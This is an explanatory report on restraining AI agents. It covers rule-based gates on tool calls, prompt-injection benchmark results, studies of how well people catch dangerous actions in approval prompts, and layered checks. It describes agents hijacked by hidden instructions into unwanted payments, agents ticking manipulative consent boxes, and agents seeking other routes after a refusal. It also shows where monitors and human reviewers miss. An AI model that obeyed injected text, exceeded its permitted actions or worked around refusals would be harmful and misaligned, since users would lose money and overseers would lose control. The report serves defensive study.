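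## What do enforced limits on actions stop?

The £2,500 cap on the clinic's purchasing account works whether or not anyone opens the 40 links in the supplier report. The cap is a simple version of what is often called a gate, a program outside the model that checks the agent's tool calls before they run. The gate compares each proposed call, such as a payment, with a written policy and the current state of the system, such as the account's past payments. It then allows the call, denies it, or refers it to a person.

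The gate needs facts that the agent can't make up. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. An agent's claim that the customer has approved a transfer changes nothing, because the agent's statements never enter the gate's records. Each decision takes a few millionths of a second, so the gate hardly slows the agent down.

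An agent can still complete a task after a denial. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a shop's agent tries to charge an exchange to a gift card. The gate denies the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. It returns these reasons to the agent, which asks the customer and then submits a corrected call that the gate allows. The confirmation covers only that exact call and works only once. Some systems ask an AI classifier instead of a person, but then a fixed rule no longer decides whether the call is allowed.

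### One rule written out

Take the rule "pay at most £200, only to known payees". A program needs an exact meaning for "known". Let x be the amount, r the recipient's account and K the set of known payees. As in NOMOS, K contains the accounts that the user has named in the conversation and those already in the account's transaction history. The gate allows a payment if

x ≤ £200 and r ∈ K,

and denies it otherwise.

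| Proposed payment | Decision |
|---|---|
| £150 to the clinic's usual glove supplier | Allow |
| £250 to the same supplier | Deny, because the amount is too high |
| £150 to an account number that appears only in an email | Deny, because the payee is unknown |
| £200 to the usual supplier, five times in one day | Allow all five |

The last row may surprise the manager. If she meant the limit to be £200 a day, the gate also has to keep a running total S of the day's payments and require that S + x ≤ £200. After £120 of payments, it would allow another £80 but not another £100. She could also set the gate to require her approval for payments between £200 and £500 to known payees. None of these versions checks whether the clinic owes the supplier any money.

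The policy also has to cover failures of the gate itself. Sankar and colleagues' gate denies a call if the data it needs are missing. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) allows a call if the gate's own code crashes. That keeps a software fault from stopping sound work but removes the protection until someone fixes the fault.

### Kinds of limit

The clinic could restrict its agent in at least seven ways.

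| Limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent can read supplier websites and stock records but can't order or change anything | A wrong report |
| List of permitted tools | The agent can search and order but has no email tool | An order of any size |
| Limit on values | No order above £2,500 | The wrong gloves at a normal price |
| Isolated environment | The agent works on a copy of the stock database | An error that staff copy into the real database |
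| Permission tied to one task | One order, for gloves, within the next hour | An order from the wrong supplier |
| Rule on data flow | No patient data in messages to outside addresses | Harm that involves no patient data |
| Delay | Orders wait two hours before they go out | An error that nobody notices in two hours |

An isolated environment protects real systems only if the agent has no route to them. In several incidents in 2026, agents reached real systems they were not meant to touch. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, list attacks on outside infrastructure among the harms agents have already done.

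Tiffany and colleagues also explain why a single list of permitted tools works badly for an agent with many different tasks. An agent needs a payment tool to refund someone who sent money last week, but not to summarise an inbox. Even a list written for the refund would let the agent send any amount to any account, because the agent doesn't know the right amount or recipient until it reads the transactions.

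In Sapien, a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. For the refund, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then lets it pay only a sender and an amount from last week's list. Tiffany and colleagues checked whether an attacker with full control of the agent could reach the harmful goal using only permitted calls. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark. In Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. The agents completed nearly as many tasks as without the policies.

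A permission can also expire. In an example banking policy from *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), the agent must check the balance before it can get permission to pay. The permission covers one payment and lasts 30 seconds. The gate does not issue it if the recipient's account number comes only from untrusted text, such as a document the agent retrieved.

Rules on data flow take account of what the agent has read. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write one such rule, which in words is:

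deny an action if it sends something outside, and depends on untrusted input, and depends on secret data.

Their system, FORGE, records which messages and files could have influenced each action. If an agent reads a supplier's document and then a confidential file, anything it writes afterwards carries the labels of both files, and the gate blocks an email to an outside address. The same email would pass if the agent had read only the supplier's document. In a small test, an agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent a secret file to an attacker in all five trials. Under each of three versions of enforced rules, it never sent the file but still sent a harmless internal email every time.

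### A test on banking tasks

In that test, the attacker had hidden instructions in a document to divert the agent from its user's task. This is called prompt injection, and researchers often use it to test enforced limits because they know in advance which harmful action to look for. AgentDojo, a public benchmark, contains 97 ordinary tasks in simulated banking, travel, Slack messaging and office work. Combining these tasks with hidden instructions gives 949 attacked runs. The benchmark scores whether the attacker achieved their goal and whether the agent finished the user's task.

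Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for the banking tasks, and NOMOS used a language model to turn it into three rules: pay only known payees, accept a new password only from the account holder, and make no change that the account holder didn't ask for. The researchers paired 16 banking tasks with nine attacks and ran each pair twice, for 288 runs.

Without the gate, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of runs with an agent based on Google's Gemma 4 and 44.1% with one based on Meta's Llama 3.3. With the gate, none succeeded with either model. The Gemma agent still attempted the attacker's action in 122 of the 288 runs, but the gate blocked it every time. The gate also stopped every attack in another 144 runs in which the hidden text included a false claim that the account holder had approved the change.

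The researchers tested other defences on the same tasks with the Gemma agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Mark outside text as untrusted | 36.5% | 77.1% |
| Repeat the user's request to the agent | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Choose a list of permitted tools for each task | 11.8% | 58.3% |
| Progent, in which a language model writes rules for each task | 5.6% | 62.5% |
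| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 70.8% |

Marking text and repeating the request only change what the model reads, so an agent that is still fooled can carry out the attack. The tool lists removed that ability, but they also removed tools that the ordinary tasks needed. The gate's effect on task completion is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.1.

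AgentDojo doesn't come with a policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one knowing what the benchmark contained. They also revised it after the first version blocked ordinary banking tasks, so the 70.8% is not a result on unseen tasks. The gate's software is proprietary, which makes the results harder for others to check. The zero is more dependable than a zero from a well-behaved model would be, because the gate always returns the same decision for the same call and recorded facts. But the zero applies only to actions that the three rules forbid.

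### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, an early design of this kind. CaMeL keeps the steps that follow from the user's request separate from untrusted data and restricts where that data may go. According to Yu and colleagues, it stopped all attacks for some models and completed 77% of tasks in its main configuration, compared with 84% for an agent without it. Across six model configurations, the drop in task completion ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points.

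Later systems show a similar range of costs.

| System and test | Agent's model | Attack success without limit | Attack success with limit | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | −3.1 points |
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0.0% | −7.2 points |
| FORGE, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 14.1% | 0.9% | −21.2 points |
| LeanGuard with read-only access, DTap | Five Qwen models | 57.9% | 5.9% | −40.6 points |

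Readers can't use the table to rank the systems, because the tests differed. AgentCap and FORGE were both tested on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but the undefended agent fell for 45.6% of attacks in AgentCap's test and 25.2% in FORGE's, so the attacks or the set-up must have differed. The 14.1% for FORGE is lower still because the agent in that comparison also had the user's request repeated to it, both with and without FORGE. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each condition only once, while Palumbo and colleagues ran theirs five times.

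FORGE's result is a reminder that attacked runs may be rare. The limit cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Even in attacked runs, the share of user tasks completed fell from 72.5% to 63.8%. Let q be the share of runs that someone attacks, L the loss from a successful attack and V the value of a completed task. If a blocked task is simply lost, the limit pays when

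q × 0.132 × L > (1 − q) × 0.212 × V + q × 0.087 × V.

If one run in ten is under attack and a completed task is worth £5, a successful attack has to cost more than about £75. If only one run in 1,000 is under attack, the threshold rises to about £8,000. A bank transfer or a leak of patient records could easily cost that much, but a badly worded calendar entry wouldn't.

A simpler limit may be good enough. In the same FORGE test, when the agent could use only the tools on a list permitted for each task, 3.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 73.4% of ordinary tasks. FORGE stopped about 21 more of the 949 attacks than the list did, but with FORGE the agent completed about 11 fewer of the 97 ordinary tasks.

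LeanGuard's large loss comes mostly from how Sankar and colleagues set it up for DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. They let the agent read customers' records but not change anything, so tasks that required changes failed. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need changes, the agent completed about the same share with the limit (75.3%) as without it (75.1%). The limit also cut the success rate of direct attacks in telecom, which put the harmful instruction in the prompt itself, from 55.1% to 2.4%. Across all the settings, the success rate of attacks that hid the instruction in other material fell from 22.3% to 3.8%.

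The same researchers also tested more detailed rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without a gate and none with one. Task success went from 72.7% without a gate to 70.9% when denials included explanations, a difference that could be due to chance, and to 68.9% when they didn't. Agents met the missing requirement and then completed 9.1% of the denied actions with explanations and 5.5% without them.

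### When a gate improves the agent's work

Blocking a forbidden action may also help the agent succeed when the action would ruin the task itself. Reddy and colleagues studied this in the airline section of τ²-bench, where the cancellation tool accepts any correctly formatted request, even if the airline's policy forbids the cancellation. In 78% of the failures they observed, the agent left the wrong information in the database and no tool reported an error.

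They added four gates, including one that checks a booking's fare, timing and insurance before a cancellation. With an agent based on GPT-4o mini, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each. In a repeat with 15 new attempts per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The gain was 19.2 percentage points on the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something, and there was no clear change on the other 24. GPT-4o mini is an old, cheap model, but GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, in a single set of five attempts per task.

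Reddy and colleagues make a limited claim from these results. Gates help when three conditions hold:

- **The system's state can settle the rule.** A program can look up whether a booking has insurance. It can't look up whether a customer deserves an exception.
- **The tool would otherwise permit the act.** In the retail section, many tools already reject forbidden requests. A set of gates there made no clear difference on eight tasks, and success fell slightly, from 62.5% to 57.8%, largely because of a mistake in one gate.
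- **Agents actually break the rule.** On another benchmark, a gate never blocked anything in 200 tasks, so it couldn't improve the results.

In one airline task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. A reminder of the policy would probably not have helped, because the agent was wrong about the facts rather than the rule.

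A gate doesn't guarantee that the agent will find an acceptable alternative. In another task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

Yu and colleagues' results on τ²-bench fit this account. In the retail section, their gate cut the share of changes that broke the policy from 30.8% to 6.9%, but task success didn't improve. Most refusals there concerned changes the customer had not confirmed. An unconfirmed change can still leave the database correct, so the benchmark may count the task as a success even though a company that has promised to ask its customers first would count it as a failure.

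### Known payees and harm done in words

An agent can do harm while obeying every rule. In 8 of the 288 banking runs behind the NOMOS gate, the Gemma agent responded to the hidden instructions by paying someone already in the account's history. The attacker got nothing, but the user hadn't asked for the payment. The Llama agent did this in 11 of 140 runs and sent $41,250 in total, including four payments of $10,000 during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

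The rule allowed these payments because the payees were known. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for it, but they haven't tested this. A cap on the daily total would have stopped the $10,000 payments, though not smaller unwanted ones, so there is good reason to combine "at most £200" with "only to known payees".

Gates on tool calls also can't stop harm done by text alone. Sankar and colleagues looked separately at attacks on customer-service and travel agents in which the reply itself was harmful. These succeeded in 30.2% of runs with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. Some medical attacks, such as those that led the agent to ignore a patient's allergies, could also succeed through the reply alone.

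### Missing and faulty rules

A gate enforces only the rules it is given. NOMOS let through 40 retail changes that broke the policy, and 21 of them broke two requirements that nobody had turned into rules. Some successful attacks on AgentCap used details of a tool call that no rule protected, or text that nobody had marked as untrusted. FORGE can block only actions that pass through channels it monitors.

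Rules can also contain mistakes, especially when a language model drafts them. NOMOS checks its draft rules automatically, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts because they couldn't work as written. One retail requirement was to establish the customer's identity first. The draft rule blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools for looking up the customer, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

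Faulty rules can also fail to block anything. In AgentDojo's Slack tasks, one draft checked a "recipient" field on tools that had no such field, so it never blocked a call to them. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 runs with that version and in none after NOMOS replaced the rule. If a rule has never blocked anything, it may be broken, or the agent may never have tried anything forbidden. An organisation can find out which by submitting a forbidden call in a test account.

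The quality of rules varies even within one project, and a gate applies a bad rule as consistently as a good one. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the correct solution to the task. Their cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them wrong. Their baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but the correct solution required 40 of them.

### Useful work that a gate blocks

The same kind of rule can barely hinder an agent in one job and make another job nearly impossible. Yu and colleagues wrote a policy for each of the four AgentDojo settings and tested the policies with the Gemma agent.

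| Setting | Attack success, without gate → with gate | Ordinary tasks completed, without gate → with gate |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Slack messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In the Slack tasks, the main rule allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and links that the user had named. But a user may ask for a summary of an article that a colleague posted, without giving the link. The agent then has to open a link it found in a message, which is also where it would find an attacker's link. The rule can't separate the two, so a stricter version blocks more useful work and a looser one allows more attacks. This was less of a problem in the banking tasks because users mostly named the payee or had dealt with them before. Even so, the gate blocked payment of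 a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

The clinic manager would have the same problem with "only known payees". She asked the agent to find a new supplier, whose account would not yet be on the list. The gate would block the order until she confirmed the account number with the supplier and added the account herself.

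## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

The clinic's gate can pause a payment to a new supplier instead of refusing it, and show the manager an approval prompt with the amount and account number. This lets the agent do work that a fixed rule would block, but it protects the clinic only if the manager rejects the payments she should. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked users by default to approve any command that could change something before it ran.

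### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

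Anthropic tested auto mode on the same commands. In auto mode, an AI model called a classifier allows or blocks each of the agent's actions without asking the user.

| | Dangerous commands blocked | Dangerous commands allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) |
| Auto mode | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) |

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. We can be much less sure that the figure applies to other people. The testers had no code of their own to lose and faced no consequences for clicking "yes". Some may have assumed, correctly, that a test environment was safe. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they stood to gain more from a right answer, so programmers working on their own projects might refuse more often. But they might also be busier, and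 they would have no reason to think anyone was watching, which could make them refuse less often.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and used the result to justify making auto mode the default. The article doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment.

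Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the article doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when to show a dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest all along.

Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, even if it explains the whole decline, because about 83% of testers approved the command early on. Many probably didn't read it, or read it without understanding what it would do, so shorter sessions would not have helped them much.

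Approval prompts can be worth having even at a catch rate of 13.6%, because a click takes so little time. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful and each harmful action costs £5,000. Each prompt then prevents an average of £0.68 of harm (0.001 × 0.136 × £5,000). At £48 an hour, that pays for about 51 seconds of someone's time. A five-second glance costs about 7p, so the prompt is worth having unless it breaks someone's concentration for a few minutes. At a catch rate of 5%, the break-even time falls to about 19 seconds. The greater danger is that a company relies on its staff to catch most harmful actions and leaves out other protection.

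### People who did much better

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found that people refused far more unwanted actions. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed each action. People in the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

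Yan's counts and the differences between the groups imply roughly these results:

| Who decided | Unwanted actions blocked |
|---|---|
| A person, for every action | 60% |
| A model, for every action | 54% |
| The user's own rules | 40% |

People therefore did about as well as the automated reviewer. The six-point gap between them could easily be due to chance, because a typical group had fewer than 40 people.

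Several differences could explain why Yan's participants blocked 60% and Anthropic's testers 13.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw only one dangerous command. Yan's participants also answered at most 18 prompts. They had practised on two examples of each kind of consequence, and the prompts described actions like spending and deleting, which people can understand without technical knowledge. Real agents overstep far less often than seven times in 18, so people would probably block less than 60% of unwanted actions in everyday use. Still, the study shows that people can refuse unwanted actions when they understand them and are expecting them.

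In the third group, the rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people blocked fewer unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision until the agent was about to act. The agent carried out 148 unwanted actions. People had approved 133 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule. People may also relax once they have written rules, even if the rules only send decisions back to them, but the study compared whole designs and can't isolate the cause. The rules also didn't reliably save time compared with a prompt for every action, once Yan included the time people spent setting them up.

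### Why users approve commands but reject plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate for prompts suggests that many people click without reading.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence for that. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%, and a reviewer who never reads anything will approve 100%. We can't distinguish the two by their approval rates, which is why the experiment with planted commands is useful.

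The 39% is also hard to interpret because users can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger. They may want a different approach, or realise they described the task badly. In Anthropic's February study of how people use its agents, the most common reason Claude Code stopped by itself was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), so rejecting a plan can be an ordinary part of deciding what to build.

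Users probably pay more attention to plans than to individual commands. They see a plan before the work starts, when they are still thinking about the task and can easily change the approach, and it is written in ordinary language. Commands come up for approval during the work, perhaps dozens of times an hour, and may be hard to read even for a programmer. Measuring how much these differences matter would require putting the same harmful step in a plan for some users and in a command prompt for others, then comparing how often each group refuses it.

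Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. The experiment measured how people respond to prompts, so it doesn't cover these sessions.

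### Harm in flagged sessions

To compare the two methods in real use, Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as severe if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database.

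Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either method leads to harm overall. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. At the published rates, about six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain severe harm. Auto mode would then have a much lower rate of severe harm among flagged sessions but slightly more cases in total. Anthropic would have to publish the number of sessions and flags for each method to rule this out.

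Users also chose their own mode. Those who turned on auto mode before it became the default may have been more skilled or used it for safer work, which would make the mode look safer than it is. It could also look riskier than it is, because it lets the agent work longer without a break, and longer sessions leave more time for something to go wrong. The comparison fits the experiment's result but adds little independent support for it.

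### How experienced users supervise

People approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's February study found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

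Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions follows from the change itself, because someone who approves every action can stop the agent by clicking "no" and has little need to interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

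The reasons for interrupting also suggest that people were mostly steering the work. They interrupted most often to give missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action. The 9% interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous actions.

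Watching is also harder during long tasks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% had grown to over 45 minutes, which is longer than the half hour Bainbridge says people can watch effectively.

People seem less involved in complex work. Among the tasks that Anthropic's business customers gave their agents, 87% of tool calls for the simplest showed some human involvement, compared with 67% for the most complex. Claude made these estimates and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so both are upper bounds. In Claude Code, the agent partly made up for the lower involvement by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic admits that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

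Interviews with 17 developers give a fuller picture of what people do besides clicking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control:** setting up the agent and its limits before giving it a task.
- **Co-planning:** working out the plan together with the agent.
- **Real-time monitoring:** following the work while it happens.
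- **Post hoc review:** examining the result afterwards.

The first two happen before the agent has done anything, so a study that counts only clicks on approval prompts would miss them. It would also make developers look careless for letting the agent run, even if they had carefully restricted it first.

The developers also took shortcuts. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Others, according to a later paper that Passi co-wrote, assumed that the agent would follow its plan. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

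Like the researchers, 12 of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, because developers at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential work. All 17 used agents regularly, and 12 used them every day. The interviews show which methods such developers use, but can't show how common each method is or how many errors it catches.

### When a risky step looks ordinary

A person who can stop an agent also has to notice when to do so. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they were involved. The strategy affected how many problematic actions people faced more reliably than it affected whether they corrected the ones they could see.

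Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people didn't get correspondingly better at stepping in. The reduction in problematic actions can still be a large gain. In an invented example where these actions fall from 20 to 10 per 100 tasks and people correct 30% of them in both cases, the number left uncorrected falls from 14 to 7. The benefit then comes from better instructions at the start rather than from more alert reviewers.

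Interviews in the same study suggested that people's success in stepping in depended both on the controls they had and on whether a risky moment looked like one that called for a decision. A stop button doesn't help someone who sees only another routine form. Similarly, when Dissanayake and colleagues asked people to check code with hidden faults, participants considered the risks of the particular task in only 40 of 71 cases.

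Some websites deliberately make risky steps look ordinary. A "dark pattern" is a design, such as a pre-ticked box for a paid extra, that manipulates people into doing something they didn't intend. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 kinds of dark pattern on agents working alone, people working alone, and people supervising an agent. The supervisors could watch the agent, take over, and hand control back.

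Agents often failed to recognise the manipulation. Even when they mentioned it in their written reasoning, they tended to put finishing the task first. In one case, a misleading question made consent to personalised advertising look compulsory, so an agent subscribing to a content creator's page ticked the box without asking the user. People working alone fell for dark patterns for other reasons, mainly habit and mental shortcuts.

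Supervision helped people and agents avoid more of the traps, but not all of them. Supervisors focused on some parts of the screen and overlooked others, and they found the work mentally demanding. The study used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer agents may avoid more of the traps, but the supervisors' difficulties are less likely to have changed. If a glove supplier's checkout page has a pre-ticked box for a monthly repeat order, the clinic manager could miss it while watching the agent complete the purchase, just as she might when ordering the gloves herself.

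### The dispute over approval

Amazon's security staff have largely given up on asking people to approve each action. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, explained why in an interview with The Register, summarised by the French site Clubic. He argued that people who approve an agent's decisions start out careful but gradually become careless, much as hospital staff stop reacting to alarms after enough false ones. The decline can go unnoticed for a long time because no serious incident follows straight away.

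Brandwine's second reason is that when someone simply refuses an action, the agent looks for another way to reach the same goal. If an agent told to upgrade a database treats deleting it as a reasonable step, the person who refuses may have to recognise the same danger again in other forms. Amazon got better results when it told the agent why the action was forbidden.

Amazon prefers two levels of automated permission. Fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on deleting whole servers, always apply. A second set of rules, generated for each task from what the user wants, limits what the agent may do. Both are rule-based gates, like those that block payments to unknown payees. Brandwine said people still make the decisions but no longer have to make the same one repeatedly. Amazon sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

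The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* lists Google, Microsoft and IBM as agreeing with Amazon. According to Clubic, IBM's managers still want people to be accountable at every stage of building and using an agent, but without having to approve every action.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that current approval prompts work badly, but they blame the way companies design agents. Users have to get their own work done while judging whether each step is safe, using information that is long, technical and arrives faster than anyone can read it. The paper also argues that heavy use of AI weakens the skills a supervisor needs. This loss would happen more slowly than the decline within one session in Anthropic's experiment, and rest breaks wouldn't reverse it. The evidence cited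 for this loss is mixed in quality and includes early results on brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

Careless approvals could end up in the feedback that trains future models, which may then learn to repeat actions that nobody examined.

They propose supporting the supervisor's attention. They want developers to add friction at well-chosen points and to build displays that help people regain their grasp of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep up their skills in the work itself. Friction could mean having to type a reason before approving a deletion. That might make people think, though they could also learn to type a stock reason without thinking. Two of VArify's six users sometimes overlooked the box they had to tick.

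Friction is practical only if prompts are rare. At 30 seconds each, typing reasons for 100 prompts takes 50 minutes, while five prompts take two and a half. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a related argument, that a system which refers too many actions to a tired reviewer can become less safe. Let s be the share of dangerous actions that the system refers to a person, and d the share of those that the person refuses. The person then stops

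s × d

of all the dangerous actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session and refers all of them, so s is 1. If the reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first half and 5% in the second, roughly as in Anthropic's experiment, the average is 11%. If the system refers only the ten riskiest actions, d stays at about 17%. Referring fewer actions then works better as long as those ten include more than about 65% of the dangerous ones (0.11 / 0.17). An attacker could exploit the same weakness by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before the harmful one.

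The calculation assumes that the number of prompts caused the decline. Yan's results are a reason for caution about that assumption. People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything, yet they let more unwanted actions through. Catching 17% of the riskiest actions would also still be poor. Reducing the number of prompts may be necessary for careful review but not sufficient.

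Anthropic's position falls between the two. Its February study argued against laws that would require a person to approve every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It favored focusing on whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. Like Amazon, Anthropic gains from fewer interruptions, since customers get more work out of its product. But when it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised users to review for themselves any high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on.

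Anthropic gives this advice despite having just reported a catch rate of 13.6% for human review. Auto mode also let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and a single miss on a live system can do a lot of damage. It is reasonable to expect a higher catch rate from an engineer who sets aside time to examine one important change than from a tester who answers a prompt in the middle of another task. The engineer knows what the system does and has a good deal to lose, but Anthropic gives no figure for this kind of review.

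None of the three defends an approval prompt for every action. They differ on whether to put more effort into rules and classifiers or into helping people pay attention. Repeating Anthropic's experiment with a required reason, or with plain descriptions like Yan's in place of raw commands, would help settle this. So would planting harmless test commands in programmers' real work, with their employer's agreement.

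The clinic manager is in a better position to catch a dangerous action than most people in these studies. New suppliers are rare, so she might see one such prompt a month, and it would concern money she is responsible for. But "Pay £2,100 to this account?" gives her nothing to compare the account number with. If the prompt also shows that the number came from an email and isn't on the supplier's website, she has a reason to phone the supplier before she approves the payment.

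## Do several layers catch more than one?

The clinic manager can use three layers to guard against a bad order by reading the agent's report, checking the price on the supplier's page, and keeping the £2,500 cap on the account. For most errors, only one of the three will help. An order at the wrong price can still stay under the cap, and the price check won't catch an order for too many boxes because the supplier's page doesn't show how many the agent is about to order.

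Suppose an agent makes 20 errors, ten of them wrong prices and ten wrong quantities. If the source check catches 80% of the wrong prices and the cap catches 90% of the wrong quantities, two wrong prices and one wrong quantity get through, or 15% of the errors. Multiplying the layers' miss rates (20% and 10%) to get 2% makes sense only when both layers have a chance to catch the same error.

### Either may block, or both must agree

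An organisation can combine two checks on the same error in two ways. It can block an output if either check rejects it, or only if both do. Let m₁ and m₂ be the miss rates of the two checks, and f₁ and f₂ their false alarm rates. If the checks err independently, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
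| Either may block | m₁ × m₂ | 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) |
| Both must agree | 1 − (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) | f₁ × f₂ |

Suppose two checks each miss 20% of errors and wrongly reject 5% of sound outputs, and they make their mistakes independently. If an output is blocked when either check rejects it, the pair misses 4% of errors and blocks 9.75% of sound outputs. If an output is blocked only when both checks reject it, the pair blocks just 0.25% of sound outputs but misses 36% of errors.

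Security engineers call stacking protections defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the claim behind it, that the combined miss rate is the product of the layers' individual miss rates. The paper argues that everyone recommends layers but nobody calculates how much protection each layer adds.

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action only if two stages agree, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). A fast first stage gives a yes or no on each action and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and decides whether to block it.

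| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that overreached | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

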